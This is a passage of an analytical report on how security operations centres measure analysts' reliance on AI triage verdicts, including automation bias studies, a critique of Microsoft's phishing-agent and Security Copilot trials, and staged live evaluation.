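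weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If an analyst first estimates a 30% chance of an attack, then raises it to 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 80%, the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4. Neither measure shows whether the change was an improvement.

Asking analysts for a first decision also changes the behaviour under study. It makes them look at evidence they might otherwise have skipped and gives them an answer to defend. This may be why people rely less on an AI when they form their own view first. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used a two-step or multi-step procedure, so most of this research describes people who had already committed to an answer.

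For a tool that shows its verdict first, comparing its users with a separate unaided group is more suitable. This doesn't show which analysts the AI misled, but it preserves the normal order of work.

### Two sources of loss

An analyst can't know in advance which of the AI's verdicts are right. If the AI is right on 90% of alerts that look alike, the analyst will make the most correct decisions by following it on all of them. The simple table would still count following it on the other 10% as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information.

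In the example above, the analyst's first decision and the AI's verdict differed on 50 alerts. Suppose 30 of these came from ordinary rules, where the AI was right 27 times, and 20 came from rules that need local knowledge, where the analyst was right 17 times. An ideal decision-maker who knew these rates would follow the AI on the ordinary rules and reject it on the others, getting 27 + 17 = 44 right. The analyst got 34 right, so the total loss is 10.

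Part of this loss comes from following the AI too seldom. The analyst followed it 22 times, compared with 30 for the ideal decision-maker. If the ideal decision-maker could follow it only 22 times, they would do so only on ordinary rules, and on average would get

22 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 + 17 = 37.6

right. The loss from misplaced reliance is therefore 44 − 37.6, or 6.4 alerts. The remaining 3.6 (37.6 − 34) come from following the AI on the wrong alerts, which is a failure to tell good advice from bad.

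This analyst might recover some of the 6.4 alerts after learning how often the AI is right when they disagree, but recovering the 3.6 would require help recognising the alerts the AI handles badly. Researchers can also do this calculation with the cost-weighted loss instead of the number of correct decisions.

When researchers compare an analyst with an ideal decision-maker, the result depends on what information they assume the analyst could use. If they give the ideal decision-maker details that never appeared on the analyst's screen, they will blame the analyst for a fault in the interface. They also need enough cases to estimate the AI's accuracy for each type of alert. With only two or three alerts of a type, chance can make the ideal decision-maker look much better than any real person could be.

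### Experiments on automation bias

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. The report cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 US crowd workers checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. They believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

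Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but accuracy did not differ after the researchers controlled for other factors. A SOC creates a similar imbalance if analysts can accept a verdict with one click but have to write a justification to override it. Analysts would probably override fewer verdicts, both correct and incorrect. Even if accuracy stayed the same, the SOC would be worse off if it had fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

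About half the participants had completed a survey of their attitudes to AI, most of them a week earlier. Those with more favourable attitudes overlooked more errors and were less accurate. This result may not hold in a SOC, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours suspicious participants. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of wrong verdicts and accepts 75% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 65% and accepts 85%. If four in seven verdicts are wrong, the sceptic is slightly more accurate (75% against 74%). If one in 20 is wrong, the enthusiast is much more accurate (84% against 75%), but still catches fewer of the AI's errors.

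Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules to recognise. An analyst may likewise notice a wrong address in an AI's report but miss a wrong conclusion drawn from the right address. This difference is another reason to use the AI's real errors in a trial where possible.

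Experts also give up correct answers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI model. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in 38.

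Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI could have misled someone. For example, if experts had started with a correct answer and then received wrong advice 120 times, the rate would be 32%. But some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A person who estimates 24% one day could easily say 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

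The AI still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a 10-second countdown. The countdown didn't change how often they gave up a correct answer (19 times in each condition), but their estimates in those cases were further from the truth with it, which a count of wrong switches alone would not show. Time pressure in a SOC comes more from a long queue than from a countdown, so the effect there may differ.

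*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

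The cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but one group over-relied on it twice as much as the other. A trust questionnaire would not have revealed this difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better results. Skill at the task may also explain them. In practice rounds with two possible answers, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets had also volunteered and took part in 2025, three years after the public.

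The study also reports "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of trials in both groups. This is not a rate of under-reliance, because it appears to include trials in which participants already agreed with the AI's correct advice and so had nothing to change. In a two-step study, researchers have to exclude trials that began in agreement before they count rejections.

### From lay participants to analysts

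Most research on reliance involves people with no training in the task. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. The experiments with trained participants suggest that results from untrained people overstate how often an analyst would follow a wrong verdict. More experienced pathology professionals gave the AI's estimate less weight, and the cadets accepted wrong advice less often than the public did.

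The review by Ziadeh and Knoche suggests the same. Besides the studies that found no automation bias, it includes three in which experts doing realistic tasks showed some, but the evidence for it was much weaker than in other studies. In two more, experts showed automation bias on tasks unlike their usual work, so expertise alone may not be enough to prevent it. The numbers are small, and the review's counts are inconsistent, as it reports nine studies with automation bias but describes ten.

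Expertise does not remove the problem, as the pathology experiment and Bono's trial show. Short experiments may also overstate how careful experts are, because the participants know they are being watched and haven't had months of mostly correct AI verdicts to make them complacent. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time. A SOC should therefore not expect its analysts to stay as careful as experts in a one-hour study.

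Researchers can test how well results from lay participants apply to analysts by giving students and analysts the same alerts and the same AI verdicts. They would compare how much a wrong verdict lowers accuracy in each group, relative to unaided people from that group. Comparing only final accuracy would confuse resistance to bad advice with skill at triage. If wrong verdicts lower accuracy equally in both groups, students can stand in for analysts in later tests of that interface. If not, the researchers will know how large the difference is for that kind of alert.

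AI could also erode the expertise that seems to protect analysts. In the Swimlane survey, 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills. This is also self-reported, but a SOC could check it by having analysts triage a set of known alerts without AI every few months.

### Explanations as a remedy

In experiments, an AI's explanations often make people more willing to follow it without making them better at spotting its mistakes, even though an explained verdict should make bad reasoning easier for analysts to notice.

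In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations increased agreement by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong. More agreement improves the overall score when most of the advice is right, but it doesn't help when the AI is wrong, which is when a SOC most needs an analyst to disagree.

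The type of explanation also affects reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all. The size of that loss is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 24.6%). In triage, an AI that shows ten similar alerts that colleagues closed might help an analyst accept a correct closure, but also make them less willing to escalate an attack that resembles those alerts.

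Other research gives little reason to expect a large benefit from explanations. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in performance between people given AI advice with explanations and people given the advice alone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. The paper proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. A SOC that tried this would need to detect when an analyst's trust is low and check that the explanations don't persuade analysts to accept wrong verdicts.

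Giving analysts the underlying evidence may work better than giving them more argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at evidence. A trial could test the idea by showing two groups the same wrong verdicts, giving one group the AI's written reasons and the other direct links to the logs.

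### Independent judgement first

A two-step procedure can also be built into analysts' regular work, requiring them to record a decision before they see the AI's verdict. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improved reliance, but they found no effect from displaying the AI's uncertainty.

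The main drawback is the extra time. In the earlier example, an alert took 14 minutes to investigate by hand and an AI draft took 6 to check. An analyst who investigated every alert before checking the draft could need 20 minutes per alert, which is longer than working without the AI.

Analysts under pressure may also avoid the extra work of judging each alert before seeing the AI's verdict. When nearly all alerts are harmless, they can enter "harmless" every time to reveal the verdict and still be right nearly every time. If the AI then flags an attack and they switch, researchers will record a correct change of mind, although the analysts never made a real first judgement. Researchers can detect this by checking activity logs to see whether analysts opened the evidence before their first decision.

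Analysts can become too attached to even a sincere first judgement. Rosbach and colleagues observed that their experts seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the advice was right. A SOC that adopts the procedure could therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance, so it has to measure both.

Requiring a first decision on only a random sample of alerts would take less analyst time. With the same times, a 5% sample would raise the average from 6 minutes to 6.7. Analysts would still get some practice working alone, and the SOC would collect data on how they respond to the AI. However, if the AI is wrong once in 100 alerts, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten wrong verdicts, too few to estimate over-reliance precisely.

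## Reading the results of controlled trials

Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent is one of the few triage studies to compare professional analysts with and without AI. In its headline results, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute and had a 77% higher F1 score. Both figures combine the analysts' decisions on the emails the agent flagged with the agent's own closures of the rest. When analysts read emails the agent had not flagged, they were more likely than unaided analysts to miss an attack.

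### The phishing triage trial

Microsoft employees had reported the emails as suspicious. Bono gave 25 of them to each of 167 outside analysts through an online survey. For each email, analysts could open a folder with a screenshot, the raw text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages, and sanitised attachments. They then marked the email malicious or not malicious, and could not go back.

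The 52 analysts in the control group received their emails in random order. The 56 in the AI group saw the agent's verdict beside each email and could open its explanation. The 59 in the order-only group received their emails in the same order as the AI group but saw no verdicts.

With the seeded errors, the agent flagged four of the five attacks and one of the 20 harmless emails in each queue. The sorted queues listed these five emails first, then the 20 that the agent called harmless, including the attack it missed.

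The product normally closes emails that the agent judges harmless, so analysts see only the flagged ones. Bono calls this form of automatic closure the "resolve-benign" protocol. Analysts in the trial judged all 25 emails, so Bono estimated the protocol's effect afterwards by keeping their decisions on the flagged emails and using the agent's verdicts for the others. This calculation is reasonable, but analysts who know that they will see only flagged emails might judge them differently.

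### True positives per analyst minute

For analysts alone, Bono's productivity measure is

*p* × recall ÷ mean minutes per email

where *p* is the share of emails that are malicious. For analysts who review only flagged emails, it is

agent's precision × *h* ÷ mean minutes per flagged email

where *h* is the share of the agent's hits that analysts confirm.

The paper's table of times is labelled in seconds but should be in minutes. It lists 1.9 seconds for a malicious email and 2.4 seconds for a harmless one in the control group, which is too short to open a folder. In minutes, five malicious and 20 harmless emails would take 57.5, close to the 56.9 in the "full corpus" column, which must be the total for the queue. The AI group's times of 2.8 and 1.8 also fit, since they give a total of 50 minutes and the table has 50.5.

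In Bono's original sample of 93 emails, about 12% were malicious and the agent made no mistakes. At these rates, an analyst without AI needs about 234 minutes to read 100 emails and finds 9.7 attacks, or one every 24 minutes. An analyst who reads only the 12 flagged emails needs 33 minutes and finds 10.4 attacks, or one every 3.2 minutes.

That is 7.6 times as many per minute, not 6.5. The figures may differ because the formula uses the time spent on attacks the agent flagged, while the table averages that time with the time spent on the seeded misses. Bono's figure falls to 3.1 when 20% of emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%.

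Most of the gain comes from leaving emails unread. Bono applied the same calculation to the order-only group, who never saw a verdict, and attributed 83% of the gain to automatic closure and the other 17% to the verdicts and explanations. If the gain means the increase above 1, removing the harmless emails would by itself have raised analysts' rate to about 5.6 times the control group's, even if they knew nothing about the agent.

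The formula doesn't include the agent's recall. An agent that flagged one attack in ten and closed the other nine would score as well as one that flagged all ten, if its precision, the analysts' confirmation rate and their time per flagged email were the same. A SOC that chose a product by this measure alone could pick one that misses most attacks.

The paper also plots the gain against the share of malicious emails, holding the agent's precision fixed. The gain rises steeply as attacks become rarer, because unaided analysts read more harmless emails to find each attack. But an agent with constant error rates would also become less precise as attacks became rarer. If 5% of emails were malicious and precision stayed at 80%, the published times would give a gain of about 15. If the agent instead kept its error rates from the trial queue (20% of attacks missed and 5% of harmless emails flagged),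 its precision would fall to 46% and the gain to about 8.

### The F1 score

The F1 result depends even more on the agent. In the scenario where the agent makes no mistakes, it closes all harmless emails before analysts see them, so analysts cannot raise a false alarm and their precision must be 100%. They confirm 88% of the attacks, which gives an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for the control group.

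In one scenario, the agent alone would have had an F1 of 1.00. In the other, where its precision and recall are both 80%, the agent alone has an F1 of 0.80, while the agent and analysts together have 0.77. The analysts' review lowered the agent's F1 slightly in both scenarios. The paper compares the combination only with unaided analysts, not with the agent alone.

The control group's F1 appears to come from the trial queue, in which 20% of the emails were malicious. At the original rate of 12%, the same analysts would have had lower precision and a lower F1, so the 77% improvement with the agent may be an underestimate.

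### Attacks that the agent called harmless

These are the published rates for all four kinds of verdict:

| Agent's verdict | What analysts did | With AI | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Judged it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "not malicious" | Judged it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Wrong "malicious" | Judged it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Wrong "not malicious" | Judged it harmless | 46% | 17% |

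The agent's "not malicious" verdicts had two effects. Analysts raised fewer false alarms on harmless emails, and they missed more attacks. On the emails that the agent called harmless, the control group had a hit rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 35%, while the AI group had 54% and 14%. These rates give the following values of d' and the criterion:

| | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.34 | −0.28 |
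| With AI | 1.18 | 0.49 |

The criterion changed most. Analysts who saw a "not malicious" verdict required much more evidence before they disagreed with it. If only the criterion had changed and their d' had stayed at 1.34, they would have missed about 43% of these attacks, so the lower d' accounts for only about three points of the 29-percentage-point increase in missed attacks.

The drop in d' may not be real. Each analyst received only one wrong "not malicious" verdict, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is at least ±0.5. The rates are also pooled across analysts, so if some followed the agent closely and others ignored it, d' could fall even if nobody became worse at recognising attacks. The change in criterion is about three times its margin of error. But Bono used ten emails for all the wrong "not malicious" verdicts, and a different ten could give a different miss rate.

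The pay scheme may have encouraged analysts to follow the agent. Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, so accepting all 20 "not malicious" verdicts would have scored 19 points on those emails. At the published rates, analysts with AI averaged 18.5 points and the control group 15.7. Accepting every verdict would also have saved time, and speed counted as much as accuracy. The AI group also knew that 95% of these verdicts were correct. An analyst trying to maximise pay had little reason to check them, so the 46% may reflect a sensible response to the incentives as well as automation bias. A SOC would create similar incentives by rewarding analysts for closing many tickets.

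Bono concludes that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". They confirmed slightly more of these verdicts than the control group would have, both when the verdicts were right and when they were wrong, but neither difference was statistically significant. For the wrong verdicts, the 6-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to 25 points, so a large increase in over-reliance is possible.

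He also notes that the AI group spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group, which he interprets as a shift of attention to where it mattered. However, four of the AI group's five malicious emails were among the first five in the queue, when analysts were still getting used to the task. The AI group also had an extra file to read. The control group's malicious emails were spread throughout the queue. The order-only group saw emails in the same order as the AI group, so comparing those two would show whether position explains the extra time, but the paper doesn't publish the order-only group's times.

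### The case for automatic closure

Bono argues that analysts should not review emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it and the review takes a lot of time. The published rates can be used to test this. For a queue of five attacks and 20 harmless emails, they give approximately:

| Way of working | Attacks found | False alarms | Analyst minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57 |
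| Analysts with AI, reading all 25 emails | 4.1 | 3.2 | 50 |
| Analysts with AI, reading the five flagged emails | 3.5 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Agent alone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The agent's row shows the accuracy that Bono built into the queue.

Reading the five flagged emails takes 14 minutes and finds 3.5 attacks, or one every 4 minutes. Reading the other 20 takes 36 minutes and finds on average 0.54 of the one attack the agent missed, or one every 67 minutes. It also adds 2.7 false alarms. Bono says the time is better spent on the flagged emails, and these figures support that.

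The other 36 minutes still have value, because analysts find 81% of the attacks with the full review and 70% with automatic closure. Leaving analysts' time aside, the full review is better if a missed attack does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. Bono's scoring used a ratio of four, but many SOCs would set it much higher.

Whether the review time is worth it depends on how rare attacks are. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. Suppose that one missed phishing email in 10,000 leads to such a breach and an analyst costs $60 an hour (both figures are invented). Each missed email then has an expected cost of $488, while 67 minutes of review costs $67. But if only 1% of reported emails were malicious and all the error rates stayed the same, recovering one attack would take analysts about 26 hours and cost almost $1,600,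 so automatic closure would be the better choice.

Bono's argument also depends on analysts seeing the verdict when they review the closed emails. Control analysts, who didn't see it, caught 83% of the same attacks. At their pace, reviewing 20 emails would take 48 minutes, or about 57 minutes per attack found, compared with 67 minutes with the verdict, but they would raise 6.7 false alarms instead of 2.7. A SOC could therefore close most of these emails automatically and have analysts judge a random sample with the verdict hidden. It would have to mix in some flagged emails, because analysts could still be influenced if they knew that the AI had classified everything in the sample as harmless.

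The table also casts doubt on the value of the review that Bono recommends keeping. Compared with acting on every flagged email, having analysts check the five flagged emails removes about half a false alarm per queue but misses about half an attack. That is worthwhile only if a false alarm does as much harm as a missed attack. Analysts in a real SOC would know the organisation's staff and suppliers and might confirm more of the attacks. A SOC can check this by counting how often its analysts reject a correct "malicious" verdict.

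### The recall claim

Bono wanted to know whether recall with the agent would stay close to that of unaided analysts, for example within 3 percentage points. In the scenario where the agent's recall is 80%, the paper reports no statistically significant difference and concludes that productivity improves without any loss of protection.

Average recall was 0.79 in the control group and 0.70 with AI and automatic closure, a difference of 9 points. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates a difference of 4 points, with a p-value of 0.497. Both differences are larger than the 3-point margin.

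A p-value that high with an estimate of −4 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −16 to +8 points. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from a loss of one attack in six to a small improvement, so the lack of a significant difference is not evidence of no harm.

The adjustment is hard to reproduce. According to the paper, analysts with less than a year's experience had 8 to 9 points higher recall, and they made up 31% of the control group and 20% of the AI group. That imbalance explains about 1 point of the difference in recall, but the adjustment removed 5. The remaining rates don't match exactly either. The control group's results for the two kinds of attack combine to a recall of about 82%, not 79%. An outside researcher would need the individual responses to resolve these discrepancies.

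In the scenario where the agent makes no mistakes, recall improved by 13 points after adjustment (p = 0.045). But an agent that never misses an attack can't close one by mistake, so this result doesn't measure the risk a SOC would take with automatic closure.

### The Security Copilot trial

Microsoft had already run a larger trial of Security Copilot, an LLM assistant built into its security software. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, tested 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals over the following months. Half of each group had Copilot. Everyone worked on two simulated attacks. They answered multiple-choice questions about malicious scripts, the facts of the incident and how to respond, and wrote a summary of what had happened.

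| | Control score (of 15) | Copilot score (of 15) | Improvement | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 7.15 | 9.67 | 35% | 26% |
| Professionals | 9.07 | 9.74 | 7% | 23% |

Novices gained much more, probably because they had more to learn from Copilot. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what Copilot could do, so the accuracy gains may be smaller in real work. The professionals also had to work without their usual tools. On the questions about how to respond, they were 26% slower with Copilot, possibly because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

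The time savings are estimates from a regression. Edelman and colleagues measured how time varied with accuracy in the control group, then predicted how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot group's scores. This adjustment helps because many novices in the control group gave up and guessed, which is quick. But it assumes that the faster analysts would have been as accurate as the slower ones if they had taken as long, and the slower ones may have been more accurate because they were better or more conscientious.

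A later Microsoft trial shows how much this adjustment can matter. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) gave 162 administrators four tasks on the rules that control who can log in. The total time averaged 61.9 minutes without the agent and 40.4 with it, a saving of 35%. After adjusting for accuracy, the paper reports a saving of 43%.

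The novices overestimated the time Copilot saved them, putting it at 38 minutes on average when the control group took only 5 minutes longer. Some may have been estimating how long they would have needed to do equally well without help. Still, a SOC that asked its analysts how much time an AI had saved could get an answer several times too high. Novices with Copilot also rated the task as less effort (53.5 out of 100, compared with 64.0 without it), but almost as draining.

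For the written summaries, security experts listed 15 key facts and an LLM counted how many each summary contained. Novices with Copilot included 10.6 on average, and those without it included 5.9. The LLM had no instruction to look for unsupported claims, and participants could paste Copilot's summary into their answer, so a fabricated detail would not have lowered their score. The professionals' summaries contained fewer of the facts than the novices' did (7.0 with Copilot and 4.7 without), which suggests that the count measured thoroughness more than expertise.

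The results for novices changed after Microsoft first released them. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* repeated the early figures, which showed improvements of 44% overall and 73% on questions about how to respond. In the white paper, these fell to 35% and 43%, while the improvement on incident facts rose from 11% to 25%. Edelman and colleagues attribute the revisions to new rules for cleaning the data and better questions for the LLM grader. The revised results still show improvement, but changes this large are a good reason to set such rules before collecting data.

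This trial supports the claim that an assistant helps people understand an incident that someone has already identified. Participants did not triage a queue of alerts, and the researchers did not plant wrong answers in Copilot's output, so the trial can't show whether analysts with Copilot would miss fewer attacks.

### Vendors' trials as evidence

Microsoft sells the products tested in all three trials. Random assignment makes it harder for a vendor to produce a false difference between groups, but the vendor still chooses the tasks, the measures, which scenarios to put in the abstract and which trials to publish. *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024), a set of slides from Microsoft's Office of the Chief Economist, describes the results as mostly positive, but "not all". The word "selected" in the title also suggests that readers may not see every experiment. Marketing material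 rarely includes such qualifications. Microsoft's sales brochure *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* cites the company's randomised trials as evidence that the agents deliver immediate value.

Microsoft's researchers published some unflattering results, including the 46% miss rate and the novices' sevenfold overestimate of the time saved. Bono also gives enough detail to recalculate most of his figures. But his main recommendation matches how the product already works, so an outside team should test it before a SOC treats it as settled.

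| Trial | Who ran it | What it measured | What it did not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Microsoft | Verdicts on emails, time, response to wrong AI verdicts | Mental effort, fatigue, work under automatic closure |
| Edelman and colleagues | Microsoft | Answers about incidents, written summaries, time, opinions | Triage decisions, response to wrong AI output |
| Bono and colleagues | Microsoft | Accuracy and time on access rules | Triage decisions, over-reliance, long-term learning |
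| Rajhans | A manager at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor | Accuracy, time, NASA-TLX and trust with four kinds of explanation | Work without AI |

Ndichu and colleagues separate vendor and preprint evidence from peer-reviewed field studies, but they still place the Security Copilot trial in their top tier, which is for production or field evidence. That seems generous, because the participants worked in an environment Microsoft had built for the experiment.

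No independent randomised trial from 2026 appears to have compared professional analysts' triage with and without AI. Rajhans's study is the closest in subject, but it had no group without AI. Explanations that combined a confidence bar with written reasons gave the highest accuracy. Explanations that showed what would change the verdict were the most demanding, with a NASA-TLX score of 58, against 38 for confidence alone. Each person saw only four alerts with each style of explanation. Rajhans also calls changes of mind after reading an explanation "justified", although the study counted every change, including any from right to wrong.

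In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer and colleagues asked 18 Google analysts to compare summaries of 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, summaries that an LLM wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while those that an LLM and a person wrote together took less effort and were easier to read. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about LLMs in security work. Posters reported real gains in efficiency but also complained about having to verify the output. They mentioned general tools such as ChatGPT far more often than security products such as Security Copilot, so the products in vendors' trials may not be the ones that most analysts use.

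In August 2026, Thurner and colleagues were still proposing the missing experiment as future work. Junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM, while researchers varied its reasons, sources and stated confidence. Bono's results suggest two additions. One group should work under automatic closure from the start, and each analyst should face several wrong "harmless" verdicts instead of one, so that researchers can see whether a few analysts account for most of the missed attacks.

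## Measuring in live operations

A controlled trial usually lasts a few hours, which is too short for analysts to form habits or lose skills. It also can't show how an AI will handle next year's attacks, or alerts from a log source the SOC hasn't connected yet. A SOC has to measure these effects in its own queue, where nobody knows for certain which alerts are real attacks.

### What changes after the first weeks

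Analysts at the university SOC hardly used the Companion in its first four weeks, but Banstola and colleagues report that they used it on 47.9% of all tickets in the last four weeks on record. A one-month trial would have suggested that analysts didn't want it. Part of the rise probably came from improvements to the tool, including the screenshots. Analysts may also have checked its drafts less closely as it became routine, but Banstola and colleagues didn't test this.

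AI could help analysts learn the job or keep them from learning it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and there was some evidence that it helped them learn. Less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

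There is less evidence from SOCs. In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), a new recruit describes using an AI tool at the start of investigations to find an approach. The recruit may learn faster this way, or may never learn to begin an investigation without the tool. The periodic tests without AI described earlier would help show which is happening.

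Attacks change too, and a filter trained on last year's decisions may miss new ones. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing filters on alerts that are newer than the training data and reporting how performance declines over time. A model's overall recall can also fall when the mix of attacks changes, even if its recall on each kind stays the same. Suppose its recall is 95% on phishing and 60% on stolen accounts. If stolen accounts rise from 10% of attacks to 50%, and the rest are phishing, overall recall falls from 91.5% to 77.5%.

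### Introducing the AI in stages

A live evaluation starts with a baseline period before anyone sees the AI's output. The baseline should be long enough to include busy and quiet weeks and to show how much the measures vary without the AI. During this period, the SOC collects the workload measures described earlier and counts escalations. It may have to add a button that records when an analyst starts a ticket. The university SOC had no such record for tickets worked by hand, so Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's measured times with analysts' estimates of their manual times.

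Next, the AI judges the same alerts as the analysts, and the SOC stores its verdicts without showing them to the people on shift. Experts then examine the alerts on which the AI and the analysts disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest. Because neither side influenced the other, their agreement is stronger evidence that a verdict is correct than when analysts confirm an AI verdict they have already seen.

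This period also shows how many of the AI's misses analysts catch on their own. Suppose the AI misses 20 test attacks and analysts escalate 16 of them. If they later see the AI's verdicts and escalate only 10 of 20 similar misses, automation bias is a likely cause. With such small numbers, though, chance could explain part of the drop.

A hidden AI verdict might reveal a real intrusion, so someone outside the shift should promptly check every alert that the AI labeled malicious and an analyst closed. The SOC scores the analyst's original decision even if the checker reopens the case.

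The AI then goes to one team at a time, in an order drawn by lot. Managers might otherwise give it to the keenest team first and mistake that team's enthusiasm for the tool's effect. The teams still waiting show what would have happened without the AI:

| Mean minutes per alert | March–April | May–June |
|---|---|---|
| Team that gets the AI in May | 14 | 10 |
| Team still without it | 14 | 12 |

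The team with the AI became four minutes faster, but the team without it also became two minutes faster, perhaps because someone fixed a noisy rule, so a better estimate of the AI's effect is two minutes. This estimate assumes that both teams' times would have changed by the same amount without the AI, which is more believable if their times rose and fell together during the baseline. The assumption fails if the teams share a queue and the team with the AI takes the alerts that suit it, so the ticketing system should assign alerts to teams at random.

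Few SOCs have enough teams to measure the AI's effect precisely. Three teams can receive the AI in only six orders, so even if it had no effect, the order used would give the most favourable result of the six one time in six. Five teams have 120 possible orders. A small SOC can learn more by randomising individual alerts or shifts, though analysts may carry habits from one alert or shift to the next.

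Having access to an AI is also different from using it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service staff at Alibaba, estimates the effects of access and use separately. Suppose access saves a team an average of three minutes per alert, and analysts use the AI on 30% of alerts. Dividing 3 by 0.3 gives an average saving of ten minutes on the alerts where they use it. The three-minute figure is the right one for planning staff hours because it includes the alerts where analysts don't use the AI.

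The division is valid only if access makes no difference to the other 70%. In the Alibaba experiment, a worker counted as using the AI in a chat only if they adopted at least part of its suggestion. By that definition, an analyst who spends four minutes reading a bad draft and then rejects it is a non-user, even though the AI slowed them down. A SOC should therefore log when analysts open a draft as well as when they keep its text.

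Once every team has the AI, no team is left to serve as a comparison group. The SOC can instead withhold the AI's verdict on a small random share of alerts and compare those alerts with the rest. Whenever the vendor changes the model, the SOC should repeat the stage in which the AI runs without analysts seeing its verdicts, since earlier results may not apply to the new version.

### Why faster response can mislead

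SOCs already record how long incidents take to resolve, but comparing the average before and after they buy an AI can mislead because, like the mean time per alert, it depends on the mix of work. If a SOC also switches on a rule that adds many trivial incidents in the month it buys the AI, the average falls even though analysts are no faster and the SOC has more work.

To avoid some of these problems, Microsoft researchers compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*). Adoption was associated with a 30.13% shorter mean time to resolve an incident, but this estimate covers only the third month after adoption. The result held up under several changes to the statistical model.

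A comparison group controls for changes that affect everyone, such as a new wave of attacks. Matching makes the two groups alike in the characteristics the researchers recorded, but they may still differ in others. An organisation that buys Copilot may also have hired analysts, rewritten its procedures or bought other tools in the same quarter. It may have bought Copilot because its managers had already decided to speed up response. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot conclude, because of unobserved differences, that Copilot caused the improvement.

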